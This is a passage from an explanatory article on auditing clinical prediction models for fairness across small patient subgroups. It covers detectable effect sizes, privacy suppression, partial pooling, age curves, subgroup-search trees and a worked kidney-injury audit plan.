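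Until someone does, the hospital has to decide what to assume. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests that set a minimum acceptable performance for every group but place the burden of proof differently. A model passes the "optimist" test unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, and fails the "pessimist" test unless the data show that every group is above it. If the minimum sensitivity were 0.70, the results for Black patients, with an interval of 0.33 to 0.81, would pass the first test and fail the second. The pessimist test protects patients from a model that may work badly for them, but here it could also leave every child with a tool that detects far fewer events.

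### How large a gap the audit could have found

KAISEN, the audit software built by Roy and colleagues, addresses this problem by reporting how large a gap the audit could have found. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It also calculates a minimum detectable effect for each attribute, which is roughly the smallest gap that the audit would have an 80% chance of finding:

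minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of cases in the smallest group, and p is an assumed rate, which KAISEN sets at 30%. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detecting the gap. With p at 20%, an auditor can detect a gap of about 8 points between two groups of 400 cases, but with two groups of 40 the gap has to be about 25 points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,000 cases in each group.

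Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN on synthetic patients with 16 invented versions of common diseases and outcomes. The gap in the next table is the larger of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, averaged over the 16 versions.

| Attribute | Cases in smallest group | Measured gap | Minimum detectable effect | Significant in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 149 | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |
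| Age, four bands | 30 | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 112 | 10 points | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race, five groups | 9 | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Insurance | 39 | 51 points | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 3 | 70 points | 102 points | not tested |

The audit was unlikely to detect an age gap much smaller than 33 points. Without the fourth column, a reader might miss this and conclude that the model treats all ages alike. For race and insurance combined, the minimum detectable gap is above 100 points, so the audit could not reliably detect even the largest possible gap. Because Roy and colleagues had not set a minimum size for combined groups in advance, they reported the gaps between these groups, the largest in the study, without testing them or claiming them as findings.

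The minimum is only a rough guide. For disability, the gap was smaller than the minimum but significant every time. One reason is that the formula assumes both groups are as small as the smallest one. It also covers only sensitivity, while the measured gap can come from the FPR, which is calculated from many more patients. Still, the gap divided by its minimum was a better predictor of which attributes would be significant than the gap alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56.

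### The resolution limit

If an auditor keeps dividing patients, the groups eventually become too small to show whether the model treats them differently. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calls this a resolution limit and calculates where it falls for groups of different sizes. If a model turns down half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before the difference is significant. If the model turns down 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if all of them are refused. In a smaller group, everyone would be refused by chance more than 2.5% of the time, the most that a two-sided test at the 5% level allows in one direction.

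The same reasoning applies to missed cases. If a model misses 20% of cases overall, then in a group with only two cases it will miss both 4% of the time by chance, so no result in that group could show that the model performs worse for it.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) places the limit where the uncertainty in a gap exceeds the gap itself. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A 15-point gap with an interval from 4 to 26 counts as 4 points, while one with an interval from −3 to 33 counts as zero because the interval includes zero.

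Experiments in the same paper show that correcting gaps that may only be noise can worsen a model's predictions. The German Credit data had 32 groups, each with an average of 11 people with good credit in the training data, and almost none of the gaps was statistically significant. Training with a strong penalty on every observed gap raised the model's log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everybody a 50% chance of good credit. When the penalty applied mainly to gaps larger than chance would explain, the log loss stayed at about 0.53.

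A model can score zero on this measure and still be unfair. According to the paper, the measure can miss a real disparity in a small group, and the training method then does little to reduce it.

Another approach multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so small groups count for less. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for minorities. With a tolerance of 1 point, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, even if the model is wrong about everyone in it. The method also discourages data collection. If a group is 1% of the data, a 70-point gap counts as 0.7 points and is within the tolerance, but if researchers recruit enough members of the group to make it 20%, the same gap counts as 14 points. Significance tests also require a larger gap for a smaller group, but collecting more data then makes a real problem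 easier to prove.

Sometimes only a broad group has enough data for a firm finding. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) looks for patients about whom different clinical models may disagree. The strongest result with adequate statistical power came from the broad group of patients with a cardiac diagnosis. Estimates for smaller groups of cardiac patients were less certain, so an auditor who looked only at those groups might have missed the result.

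### Small cells and privacy

Publishing results for very small groups can reveal private information. Suppose a hospital audits a model that predicts HIV infection and reports one case among Honduran men over 80. Anyone who knows that such a man is a patient there may be able to work out his diagnosis. Organisations that hold health data therefore often withhold any count below a set minimum, a practice called small-cell suppression. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, for example, does not allow publication of counts from 1 to 10.

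Withholding one group's count often does not conceal it. If a report gives a total of 200 cases and lists 100, 60 and 33 for three of the four groups, readers can calculate that the fourth has 7. The auditor then has to withhold a second count or merge two groups. Publishing results for several age cut-offs carries the same risk, because subtracting the cases under 64 from those under 65 gives the number aged exactly 64.

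Hospitals that share whole datasets may use a standard called k-anonymity. It requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on all details, such as age, sex and postcode, that rarely identify anyone alone but can do so in combination. Software meets the standard by broadening values, such as changing "66" to "65 or over", and by deleting records that still lack enough matches. Broadening can reduce an attribute to two groups before an auditor receives the data, and deletion tends to remove people with unusual combinations of attributes.

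Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, tested how anonymisation affects measured fairness. They trained models on original and anonymised versions of three non-clinical datasets and repeated each experiment 40 times. On the Adult income data, the gap in true positive rate between men and women rose from about 20 percentage points with the original data to nearly 80 with k set at 100. This is a fourfold increase, although the abstract says that anonymisation can worsen such measures by up to four orders of magnitude. The gap between racial groups rose only slightly, and only for some values of k.

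The experiment assumed the worst case, in which software had to anonymise every attribute except the outcome. The models also learned from the anonymised data, so the wider gap reflects changes in the models themselves, which would not occur in an audit that only regroups patients. Deleting more records narrowed the gaps in some datasets and widened them in others. An auditor therefore cannot assume that results from anonymised data are too favourable or too harsh by a predictable amount.

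Privacy restricts what a hospital can publish more than what it can examine. The hospital's own auditor can calculate rates for fine groups on secure computers, publish rates for coarse groups, and state whether the finer analysis found a problem. Outside researchers who receive only the merged data cannot do this.

### When two groups are defensible

Two groups make sense when the cut-off between them affects care. European guidelines, for example, use SCORE2 to estimate cardiovascular risk in people under 70 and a separate model, SCORE2-OP, in older people. Comparing patients on either side of 70 shows whether one model works less well for its patients than the other. A cut-off at 65 copied from earlier papers has no such link to care.

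An auditor can also justify using two groups if the question was fixed in advance. With 400 cases, half of them women, and an FNR near 20%, an auditor who asks only whether the model misses more cases in women than in men can reliably detect a gap of about 11 points. Comparing every pair among ten equal groups, with a Bonferroni correction for all 45 comparisons, raises that figure to about 37 points. If a 15-point gap between men and women would change how the hospital uses the model, the auditor is much more likely to detect it with the single comparison.

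Merging groups is also reasonable if there is good evidence that their error rates are similar. A non-significant difference is not good evidence, because smaller groups make one more likely. An equivalence test is better, but at 270 cases per group, few hospitals could run one on their own data. They would usually need results from a larger study of the same model and measure.

If groups are too small to compare, an auditor may have to merge them without knowing whether their error rates are similar. The merged group's false negative rate is still useful if the auditor reports how many cases each original group contributed and says that their separate rates are unknown. Partial pooling can sometimes provide a rough estimate for each group instead.

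## Methods that keep more detail

An auditor can get steadier estimates without merging groups. They can keep age as a number and estimate a single curve across ages instead of a separate rate for each age group. For groups defined by ethnicity or by a combination of traits, a small group's estimate can draw on results from the other groups. If the auditor doesn't know which groups matter, an algorithm can search for them. Each approach makes up for missing data with a different assumption, and its results can be wrong if that assumption is false.

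| Approach | Input | Output | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep age in years | Each patient's age, flag and outcome | An error rate at every age | The curve has the wrong shape |
| Borrow information | Results for several groups, large and small | A steadier estimate for each group | A badly served group looks ordinary |
| Search for groups | Flags, outcomes and many patient characteristics | Groups with unusual error rates | The groups reflect chance |

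### Errors as a curve over age

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown and colleagues measure how the errors of chest X-ray models change with age, without dividing patients into age bands. They fit two logistic regressions that estimate the probability of a flag at each age. The regression on patients with the condition gives the sensitivity, and the regression on patients without it gives the false positive rate. They average the absolute values of the two slopes and call the result separation.

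The slopes are in log-odds per year. The odds of a flag are its probability divided by one minus its probability. A slope of 0.02 multiplies these odds by about 1.22 over ten years. The three X-ray models had separations of 0.01 to 0.02, which Brown and colleagues describe as a difference in performance of 11% to 22% per decade of life. That is accurate only for low rates. Multiplying the odds by 1.22 raises a 5% FPR to 6.0%, an increase of about a fifth, but raises an 80% sensitivity only to 83%.

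Separation is useful for comparing versions of a model. The team trained one set of models on data in which patients with fluid around the lungs were about 11 years older than the others, and another set on data with similar ages in both groups. Among models that had learned a similar amount about patients' ages, separation averaged 0.038 in the first set and 0.0016 in the second. Separation is less helpful for describing a single model because it averages two slopes. Slopes of 0.04 and 0 give the same separation as two slopes of 0.02, so an auditor should publish both slopes with their signs.

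Logistic regression can miss a U-shaped pattern. In the earlier U-shaped example, the best-fitting logistic curve among the cases is flat, so the cases contribute nothing to separation. To let the curve bend, an auditor can add age squared to the regression or use a spline, which joins several short curves smoothly. The auditor can then plot the estimated FNR with a 95% interval at each age. With 300 cases spread evenly between ages 20 and 90, a test of the squared term would detect the U in that example about 95% of the time.

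A smooth curve is more precise than a set of narrow bands because cases of all ages help to estimate each point. Suppose an audit has 300 cases and the model misses 20% of them at every age. Each five-year band would have about 21 cases, giving its miss rate a margin of error of 17 percentage points. A curve with age and age squared would have a margin of about 7 points at age 55 and 14 points at either end of the age range. These margins account for chance but not for a curve of the wrong shape. A squared term cannot follow a sudden jump at 65, for instance, so plotting the raw rates for a few bands on the same chart is a sensible check.

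### One number for any pattern

An auditor may want a single figure that would not miss a U. Ordinary correlation is unsuitable, as Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, explain. If a number is spread evenly between −1 and 1, its correlation with its own square is zero, even though the number completely determines the square. They use the Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation instead. This is the highest correlation anyone could obtain between two variables after transforming each of them with any function:

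HGR(U, V) = the maximum, over all functions f and g, of the correlation between f(U) and g(V)

In the example, squaring the number first gives a correlation of 1, so the HGR is 1. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* that the HGR is zero only when the two variables are independent. To check error rates, auditors can compute the HGR between age and flags separately for patients with and without the condition. If it is zero in both groups, the FNR and FPR are the same at every age.

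For missed cases, the calculation is simple. Each case is either missed or caught, so transforming that variable changes only its scale, and the best transformation of age is the FNR at that age. The formula becomes:

HGR = √(variance of the FNR across ages ÷ (overall FNR × (1 − overall FNR)))

For the U-shaped model, the variance is 80 squared percentage points and the overall FNR is 20%, so the HGR is √(80 ÷ 1,600), or 0.22. For the earlier straight-line model, it is 0.23. The two figures are almost identical, even though the U-shaped model is worst for the young and the old and the straight-line model is worst only for the old. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes HGR for not showing which people a model is worse for.

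HGR is also biased upwards in small samples, because any chance pattern counts as dependence. If a model misses 20% of cases at every age, an auditor who has 300 cases and treats each of 70 ages as a separate group will get an HGR of about 0.48 rather than 0. Grari and colleagues avoid separate groups by using two neural networks to learn the transformations, but flexible networks can fit noise too, so an auditor would still need the shuffling test described earlier.

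### AUC among similar patients

A curve of missed cases uses one patient at a time, but the AUC compares pairs. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026), in *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, get round this by giving each pair a weight. To calculate the localised AUC for one patient, they take every pair made up of someone who had the outcome and someone who did not. The pair's weight is the first person's similarity to the patient multiplied by the second person's similarity:

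localised AUC = weight of the pairs ranked correctly ÷ weight of all pairs

If everyone is equally similar, this is the ordinary AUC.

The similarity between two people depends on the distance between them, averaged over all the patient characteristics in the data. For a number such as age, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the full range. For a yes-or-no characteristic, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. The similarity is (1 − average distance)¹⁵, which falls quickly as the distance grows. Two people of the same sex whose ages differ by a fifth of the range have an average distance of 0.1 on those two characteristics and a similarity of 0.21. At an average distance of 0.3, the similarity is below 0.005.

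Ren and colleagues applied the method to PREVENT, the American equation for cardiovascular risk, with data on 17,748 people from a national health survey. They calculated a localised AUC for each person in the training data, then trained a second model to predict it from that person's characteristics. Education, age, sex, smoking and high blood pressure mattered most in this prediction. One of the published AUCs lies outside its confidence interval, so it is hard to say how much performance varied.

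A patient with few close matches gets an imprecise estimate, and people with a similarity below 0.005 contribute almost nothing to it. Ren and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as avoiding any loss of power because it never discards anyone. A low localised AUC may also only mean that similar people have similar risks, which makes them hard to rank. They acknowledge this and provide tests for it. They finish by splitting people at the median predicted value, which turns a detailed measure back into two groups. An auditor interested in age could instead base similarity on age alone and plot the result, although they do not test this.

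### How partial pooling works

Partial pooling estimates a small group's error rate by moving its own rate towards the average of all groups. The distance it moves depends on how much data the group has. A simple version is:

pooled rate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = true variance between groups ÷ (true variance between groups + the group's sampling variance)

Suppose a model misses 107 of 535 cases, a false-negative rate (FNR) of 20%, and the groups' true FNRs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, or a variance of 25. If a group's FNR is near 20%, the sampling variance of its measured FNR is about 1,600 divided by its number of cases.

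| Group | Cases | Missed | Own FNR | w | Pooled FNR | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 400 | 72 | 18% | 0.86 | 18.3% | 4 points |
| B | 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.61 | 23.7% | 6 points |
| C | 25 | 9 | 36% | 0.28 | 24.5% | 8 points |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.14 | 17.3% | 9 points |

Group A's rate hardly changes because 400 cases are enough to estimate it well. Group D's rate rises from an implausible 0% to 17.3%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks from 36 points to 7, which is closer to the gap expected with a standard deviation of 5 points.

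The result depends on the assumed spread. An auditor would normally estimate the spread by subtracting the sampling variance from the measured variance, as described under the costs of finer groups, but four groups are too few for a reliable estimate. With an assumed standard deviation of 2 points, group C's pooled FNR would be 21%, and with 10 points it would be 30%. An auditor with few groups should therefore publish the estimates under several assumptions.

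### When the outlier is real

Pooling reduces average error across groups, but it can increase error for a group whose true rate is unusual. Suppose the model misses 40% of cases in group C. With 25 cases, the group's own rate would average 40% over repeated audits, but its pooled rate would average about 26%. If the hospital set a maximum FNR of 30% for every group, group C would usually pass on its pooled rate. The pooled interval would also run from roughly 17% to 34%, which excludes the true rate.

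The problem arises because the method assumes that group rates cluster around the average, and 40% is four standard deviations away. Pooling most changes the rates of small groups with a history of poor care, which are the groups an auditor most wants to check. The auditor can publish each group's own rate and number of cases next to the pooled rate, or use a distribution with heavier tails, which gives extreme rates a higher probability. The auditor can also pull the estimate towards the average of similar groups instead of the average for everyone. More data is the best remedy, since with 400 cases the pooled rate would be about 36% or 37%.

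### Modelling the scores themselves

An FNR depends only on whether each case's score is above or below the decision threshold. With a threshold of 30%, cases with scores of 29% and 2% both count equally as missed. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) uses the scores themselves and also borrows information between groups.

Miller and colleagues begin with an evaluation model, a statistical model of the scores that the clinical model gives to different kinds of patient. Its inputs are each patient's score, outcome and demographic group, plus other facts such as blood pressure. To estimate scores for black men aged 39 to 52, the evaluation model can also use data from black men of other ages and from men of the same age in other groups. Miller and colleagues then simulate many scores for each group from the fitted model and use them to calculate the AUC, FPR or positive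 predictive value. They repeat the process on resampled data to get confidence intervals. The FNR could be calculated from the same simulated scores.

Using the scores can make an FNR estimate more precise, even without borrowing. If scores among cases follow a bell curve and the FNR is 20%, one can estimate the curve and calculate the share below the threshold. Counting missed cases would take 50% more cases to be as precise. But if the scores do not follow a bell curve, the estimate from the curve may be wrong no matter how many cases there are.

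Miller and colleagues tested the method in two settings where they knew the right answer. They simulated five million people and took samples of 10,000 or fewer. They also took samples of 5,000 patients from a dataset of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes, and tried to recover the results for the whole dataset, which they treated as the truth. The method improved estimates most in the smallest groups. But when performance in the simulated data depended on combinations of attributes, an evaluation model that left out those combinations estimated the AUC less accurately than using each group's own data alone.

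The team therefore recommends a check before anyone uses the results. The auditor fits a simple curve to each group's scores separately and tests whether it predicts held-out scores better than the evaluation model does. If the curve predicts better, the auditor should improve the evaluation model or return to the group's own rate. In the simulation, this check identified the bad estimates, but the confidence intervals were still slightly too narrow. Borrowing also makes the groups' estimates depend on each other, which makes the gap between them harder to calculate.

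### From three ethnic groups to five

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a health system in the American Midwest used a risk model to help decide which patients to transfer to a hospital dedicated to the disease. An early audit had enough data for only three racial groups: white, Black and everyone else. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, considered the third group of little use because it combined Asian patients, American Indian patients and others. They developed new estimators and repeated the audit with five groups.

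The audit asks whether the model missed patients who would have died or returned to hospital within 30 days if nobody had transferred them. This matters because a transfer might have prevented some of those outcomes. The new estimators start from a different way of writing a group's FNR:

group's FNR = overall FNR × (group's share of missed cases ÷ group's share of all cases)

If the overall false negative rate (FNR) is 20%, and a group has 5% of the cases but 10% of the missed cases, its FNR is 40%. This calculation is exact but adds no information by itself. The gain comes from estimating the two shares with regressions fitted to all the patients, instead of counting the few missed cases in each group.

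| Group | Share of the 3,649 patients | Result with the new estimators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 74.1% | Slightly more precise |
| Black or African American | 13.9% | Much more precise |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6.3% | Very different from the older estimate |
| Asian | 4.2% | Very different from the older estimate |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.5% | Interval from 0% to 100% |

The older method gave an FNR of 100% for American Indian patients, with no interval. The new interval covers every possible value, so the audit still provides no information about this group of about 55 people. The new method worked best for Black patients, even though the model had missed only 11 cases among them. Wastvedt and colleagues used five groups, putting 14 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with Asian patients and leaving out people who had chosen "other" or more than one race.

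The regressions assume that, once an auditor knows a patient's illnesses, medication and test results, the patient's ethnic group gives no further information about the outcome without a transfer. This assumption may often fail, since Movva and colleagues found in Boston that the same symptom carried different risks in different ethnic groups. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates still performed well in simulations that violated this assumption. They also tried to improve the estimates with data on 8,449 other patients from the same health system, but their method gave those data a weight of only 0.004, so almost all the information came from the original patients.

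### Trees that search for groups

Pooling requires a list of groups, and the patients for whom a prediction model works worst may not match any group on it. A performance tree searches for these patients by dividing all patients with a series of questions, such as whether they are over 62 or have ever smoked. It uses the questions that best separate patients for whom the model works well from those for whom it works badly.

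In Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, one algorithm tries every cut-off for every characteristic and calculates:

(difference in performance between the two sides)² ÷ variance of that difference

The tree-building algorithm makes the split with the highest value, then repeats the search on each side. Afterwards it removes splits that add too little to justify a more complicated tree. The output is a set of groups, each with its own AUC or error rate.

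The most cautious version of the method rarely finds groups that don't exist, but it often misses real ones. In simulations with 1,000 people each, it made no split 97.8% of the time when the model worked equally well for everyone. When the model's performance differed across four groups, the method found the right number of groups with the right characteristics only about 3% of the time. A tree without splits is therefore weak evidence of equal performance.

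Zhang and colleagues also applied the algorithm to 48,909 people in an American lung cancer screening trial, to see whether a risk model's AUC varied between groups. They ran it on the same people with 1,000 different random seeds. It made no split in 70% of the runs but did in the other 30%, so an auditor should not rely on a single run.

### Why discovery and confirmation need separate data

A search picks groups because their results look extreme, which is usually partly luck. In the earlier example of ten groups with the same true FNR of 20%, the highest measured rate averaged about 30%. Recalculating that group's FNR from the same cases would give the same rate, but in new cases it would average 20%. A tree makes the problem worse because it compares hundreds of possible groups.

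Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting the data into two independent parts, one for finding the groups and the other for measuring performance in them. The performance estimates are then unbiased, because chance patterns in the first part cannot affect them. If the search produces only one group to check, the auditor can test it at the usual 5% level without correcting for all the groups the algorithm considered. The auditor should split the data by patient rather than by hospital stay or scan, so that the same person doesn't appear in both parts. Splitting leaves fewer cases at each stage, so the auditor should use separate data only for groups that the search produced, and use all the cases for comparisons fixed in advance.

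### Six models for deaths after a heart attack

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, divide patients into groups using a method they call an unfairness tree. At each step, the method tests every characteristic for a difference in model performance and splits patients only if the difference is significant after correction for the number of characteristics. Neher and Wolfson stress that a difference in performance does not prove that a model is unfair.

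To test calibration by age, the auditor sorts patients by age and compares the cumulative share of observed deaths with the cumulative share of predicted deaths. If patients under 50 account for 12% of observed deaths but only 7% of predicted deaths, the shares differ by 5 percentage points at age 50. The auditor then compares the largest difference at any age with the differences from 500 random shuffles. Because the test does not assume that miscalibration changes linearly with age, it can detect a U-shaped pattern. It would not detect a model that predicted twice the actual risk for everyone, however, because it compares only shares. To test sensitivity, the auditor compares the cumulative share of all cases with that of flagged cases.

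Neher and Wolfson used records from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks in the early 1990s. They fitted six models of death within 30 days, from one with two predictors to a random forest with 17. They used 20% of the 30,510 patients to fit the models, 60% to search for groups and 20% to check the results. All six models had similar AUCs, between about 0.78 and 0.82, and were generally well calibrated overall.

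The trees still found groups with poor calibration. One model predicted too few deaths among 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It predicted too many among 5,993 American patients with less severe heart attacks. Most of the groups combined at least three characteristics, so comparisons by age, sex or country alone could have missed them. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure appeared repeatedly, whichever model or performance measure the team used.

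Groups with large calibration errors tended to have large errors again in the data set aside for checking. Neher and Wolfson measured this with a correlation, which shows whether the groups stay in roughly the same order but not whether their errors become smaller. If every error halved, the correlation could still be 1. Neher and Wolfson treat the results from the search as exploratory and suggest ignoring groups with fewer than 50 patients.

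### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

Trees can use only recorded characteristics. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for groups in the images themselves. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. A separate, general-purpose image model then described each X-ray as a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped X-rays with similar descriptions and similar predicted risks. The team formed the clusters on one set of about 22,000 X-rays and measured performance on another.

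| Grouping | Lowest FNR | Highest FNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 52% (male) | 54% (female) |
| Age, split at 60 | 49% (younger) | 55% (older) |
| Fifteen clusters | 2% | 90% |

An audit using two sexes and two age groups would have found gaps of 2 and 6 points. The gap across the clusters was 88 points, but part of this is circular. The algorithm used the model's own predictions to form the clusters, so it could group X-rays with high scores, and such a group will have few missed cases whatever the patients are like. The cluster with an FNR of 2% fits this description, since the model flagged almost everyone in it and the FPR was 98%. The model's AUC in this cluster was only 0.67, which suggests a real weakness too, although similar scores also make patients harder to rank.

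The cluster with an FNR of 90% contained many men with a high body mass index, a pattern that a comparison of men and women could not show. Other clusters reflected the angle of the X-ray or the presence of tubes and pacemakers, and the team could not explain some clusters. The clusters changed when the team used an image model trained on medical data. One new cluster consisted mainly of older patients, and the clinical model missed 83% of the cases in it, compared with 55% among all patients over 60.

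Bissoto and colleagues suggest referring patients to a specialist if they fall in a cluster where the model performs poorly, even before anyone knows why. Clusters are therefore a good way to find X-rays worth a closer look. They are less suitable as evidence that a model fails a particular kind of patient, because they depend on both the image model and the predictions being audited.

### Choosing the bands by algorithm

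An algorithm can also choose where to divide a single attribute such as age. The auditor has to know what the algorithm optimises, because two methods with similar names have quite different objectives.

The fairness-aware grouping of Shilova and colleagues looks for bands in which a model gives positive predictions at very different rates. The auditor chooses the number of bands, and the algorithm tries every way of placing the boundaries on a grid. It keeps the one with the largest variance between bands, weighted by their size. For two bands, the quantity is:

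share in one band × share in the other × (difference in rates)²

Because the score depends on group sizes as well as the difference between groups, the algorithm may leave a small, badly served group inside a larger one. A cut-off that separates 2% of patients from the rest, with a 30-point difference between the two groups, scores 0.02 × 0.98 × 900, or about 18. One that divides patients equally, with a 10-point difference, scores 25, so the algorithm selects it instead.

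The team tested the method on skin tone in face photographs, using a model that predicts whether people would call someone attractive. They chose this label only as an example of bias. Six bands chosen by the algorithm had a variance of 0.092, compared with 0.078 for the six bands of a standard skin-tone scale. The method compares positive predictions rather than errors. A clinical auditor could look for differences in sensitivity by applying it only to patients with the condition, but would then need new data to measure the gap.

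*Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for organisations that replace exact values, such as incomes, with bands before sharing data. It aims to give every band the same demographic mix. In the paper's example, 16 people ordered by income are split evenly between two groups. With four bands of four people, the lowest band would have three members of one group and one of the other. With bands of six, two, four and four, each band is split evenly between the groups. The algorithm searches for bands like these with sizes as equal as possible, and a looser version allows small differences in the mix when no perfect solution exists.

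Unbiased binning could help to interpret a gap between age bands. If women make up the same share of the cases in every band, differences in the share of women cannot explain why the FNR varies. However, the method does not use a model's errors, so it cannot identify an age group for which the model performs poorly. The boundaries might also fall at ages with no clinical meaning.

### A worked audit plan

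Suppose an English hospital audits a model that flags adult inpatients likely to develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In one year, 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 adult inpatients develop the condition, and the model misses 208 of them, a false negative rate (FNR) of 20.8%.

The auditor keeps age in years, the original ethnicity code, and separate fields for recorded sex and gender identity where the hospital has both. Blank entries form their own category. Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down the decision threshold, the comparisons to report and the size of gap that would matter, here 10 points. The summary splits age at 75 because a different team cares for patients from that age.

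**Plot errors against age.** A smooth curve of the FNR falls from about 50% at age 20 to 15% in the late sixties, then rises again. The rates in four bands support it:

| Age | Cases | Missed | FNR | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 80 | 32 | 40% | 29–51% |
| 40–59 | 220 | 44 | 20% | 15–25% |
| 60–74 | 340 | 51 | 15% | 11–19% |
| 75 and over | 360 | 81 | 22.5% | 18–27% |

The auditor draws the same curve for the FPR.

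**Pooling the small groups**
The next table assumes, as before, that true FNRs have a standard deviation of 5 points across ethnic groups. The model missed seven of a further 30 cases with no stated ethnicity, and the auditor reports this rate separately.

| Ethnic group | Cases | Missed | Own FNR | Pooled FNR | Interval for pooled FNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White British | 700 | 140 | 20% | 20% | 17–23% |
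| Other White | 90 | 18 | 20% | 20% | 14–27% |
| Indian | 60 | 12 | 20% | 20% | 13–28% |
| Pakistani | 40 | 12 | 30% | 24% | 17–32% |
| Bangladeshi | 25 | 10 | 40% | 26% | 18–34% |
| Black Caribbean | 30 | 6 | 20% | 21% | 12–29% |
| Black African | 25 | 3 | 12% | 18% | 10–27% |

Bangladeshi patients' own rate is 40%, with an exact interval from 21% to 61%, but their pooled rate is not alarming. The auditor cannot tell whether the high rate is due to chance or the group is a real outlier that pooling has hidden. If the true rate is 40%, about 40 new cases would give an 80% chance of confirming that it is above the hospital's average. Collecting them would take about 19 months at 25 cases a year, so the hospital needs an interim measure, such as asking clinicians to check these patients' kidney function whether or not the model flags them.

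**Search, then confirm.** The auditor randomly divides the patients in half and fits a decision tree to one half. The tree picks out women under 40, among whom the model missed 12 of 20 cases. Among women under 40 in the other half, the model missed 8 of 20, so the auditor reports 40% as the estimate. If the true rate were 20%, a rate that high or higher would occur only about 3% of the time, so the problem is probably real, though smaller than it first appeared.

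**Add the binary comparisons.** These come last and appear beside the details that they leave out:

| Attribute | Two-group FNRs | Gap and 95% interval | Detail to print beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Under 75: 19.8%; 75 and over: 22.5% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) | 40% at ages 18 to 39 |
| Sex | Men: 21.2%; women: 20.4% | 0.7 points (−4.3 to 5.8) | 40% among women under 40, in the confirmation half |
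| Ethnicity | White: 20.0%; other stated groups: 23.9% | 3.9 points (−2.9 to 10.7) | 10 of 25 cases missed among Bangladeshi patients |

The intervals for age and sex lie within the 10-point limit, so the auditor can say that the two broad groups in each pair have similar FNRs. The interval for ethnicity extends just beyond the limit, so the auditor cannot tell whether even the two broad ethnicity groups have similar FNRs.
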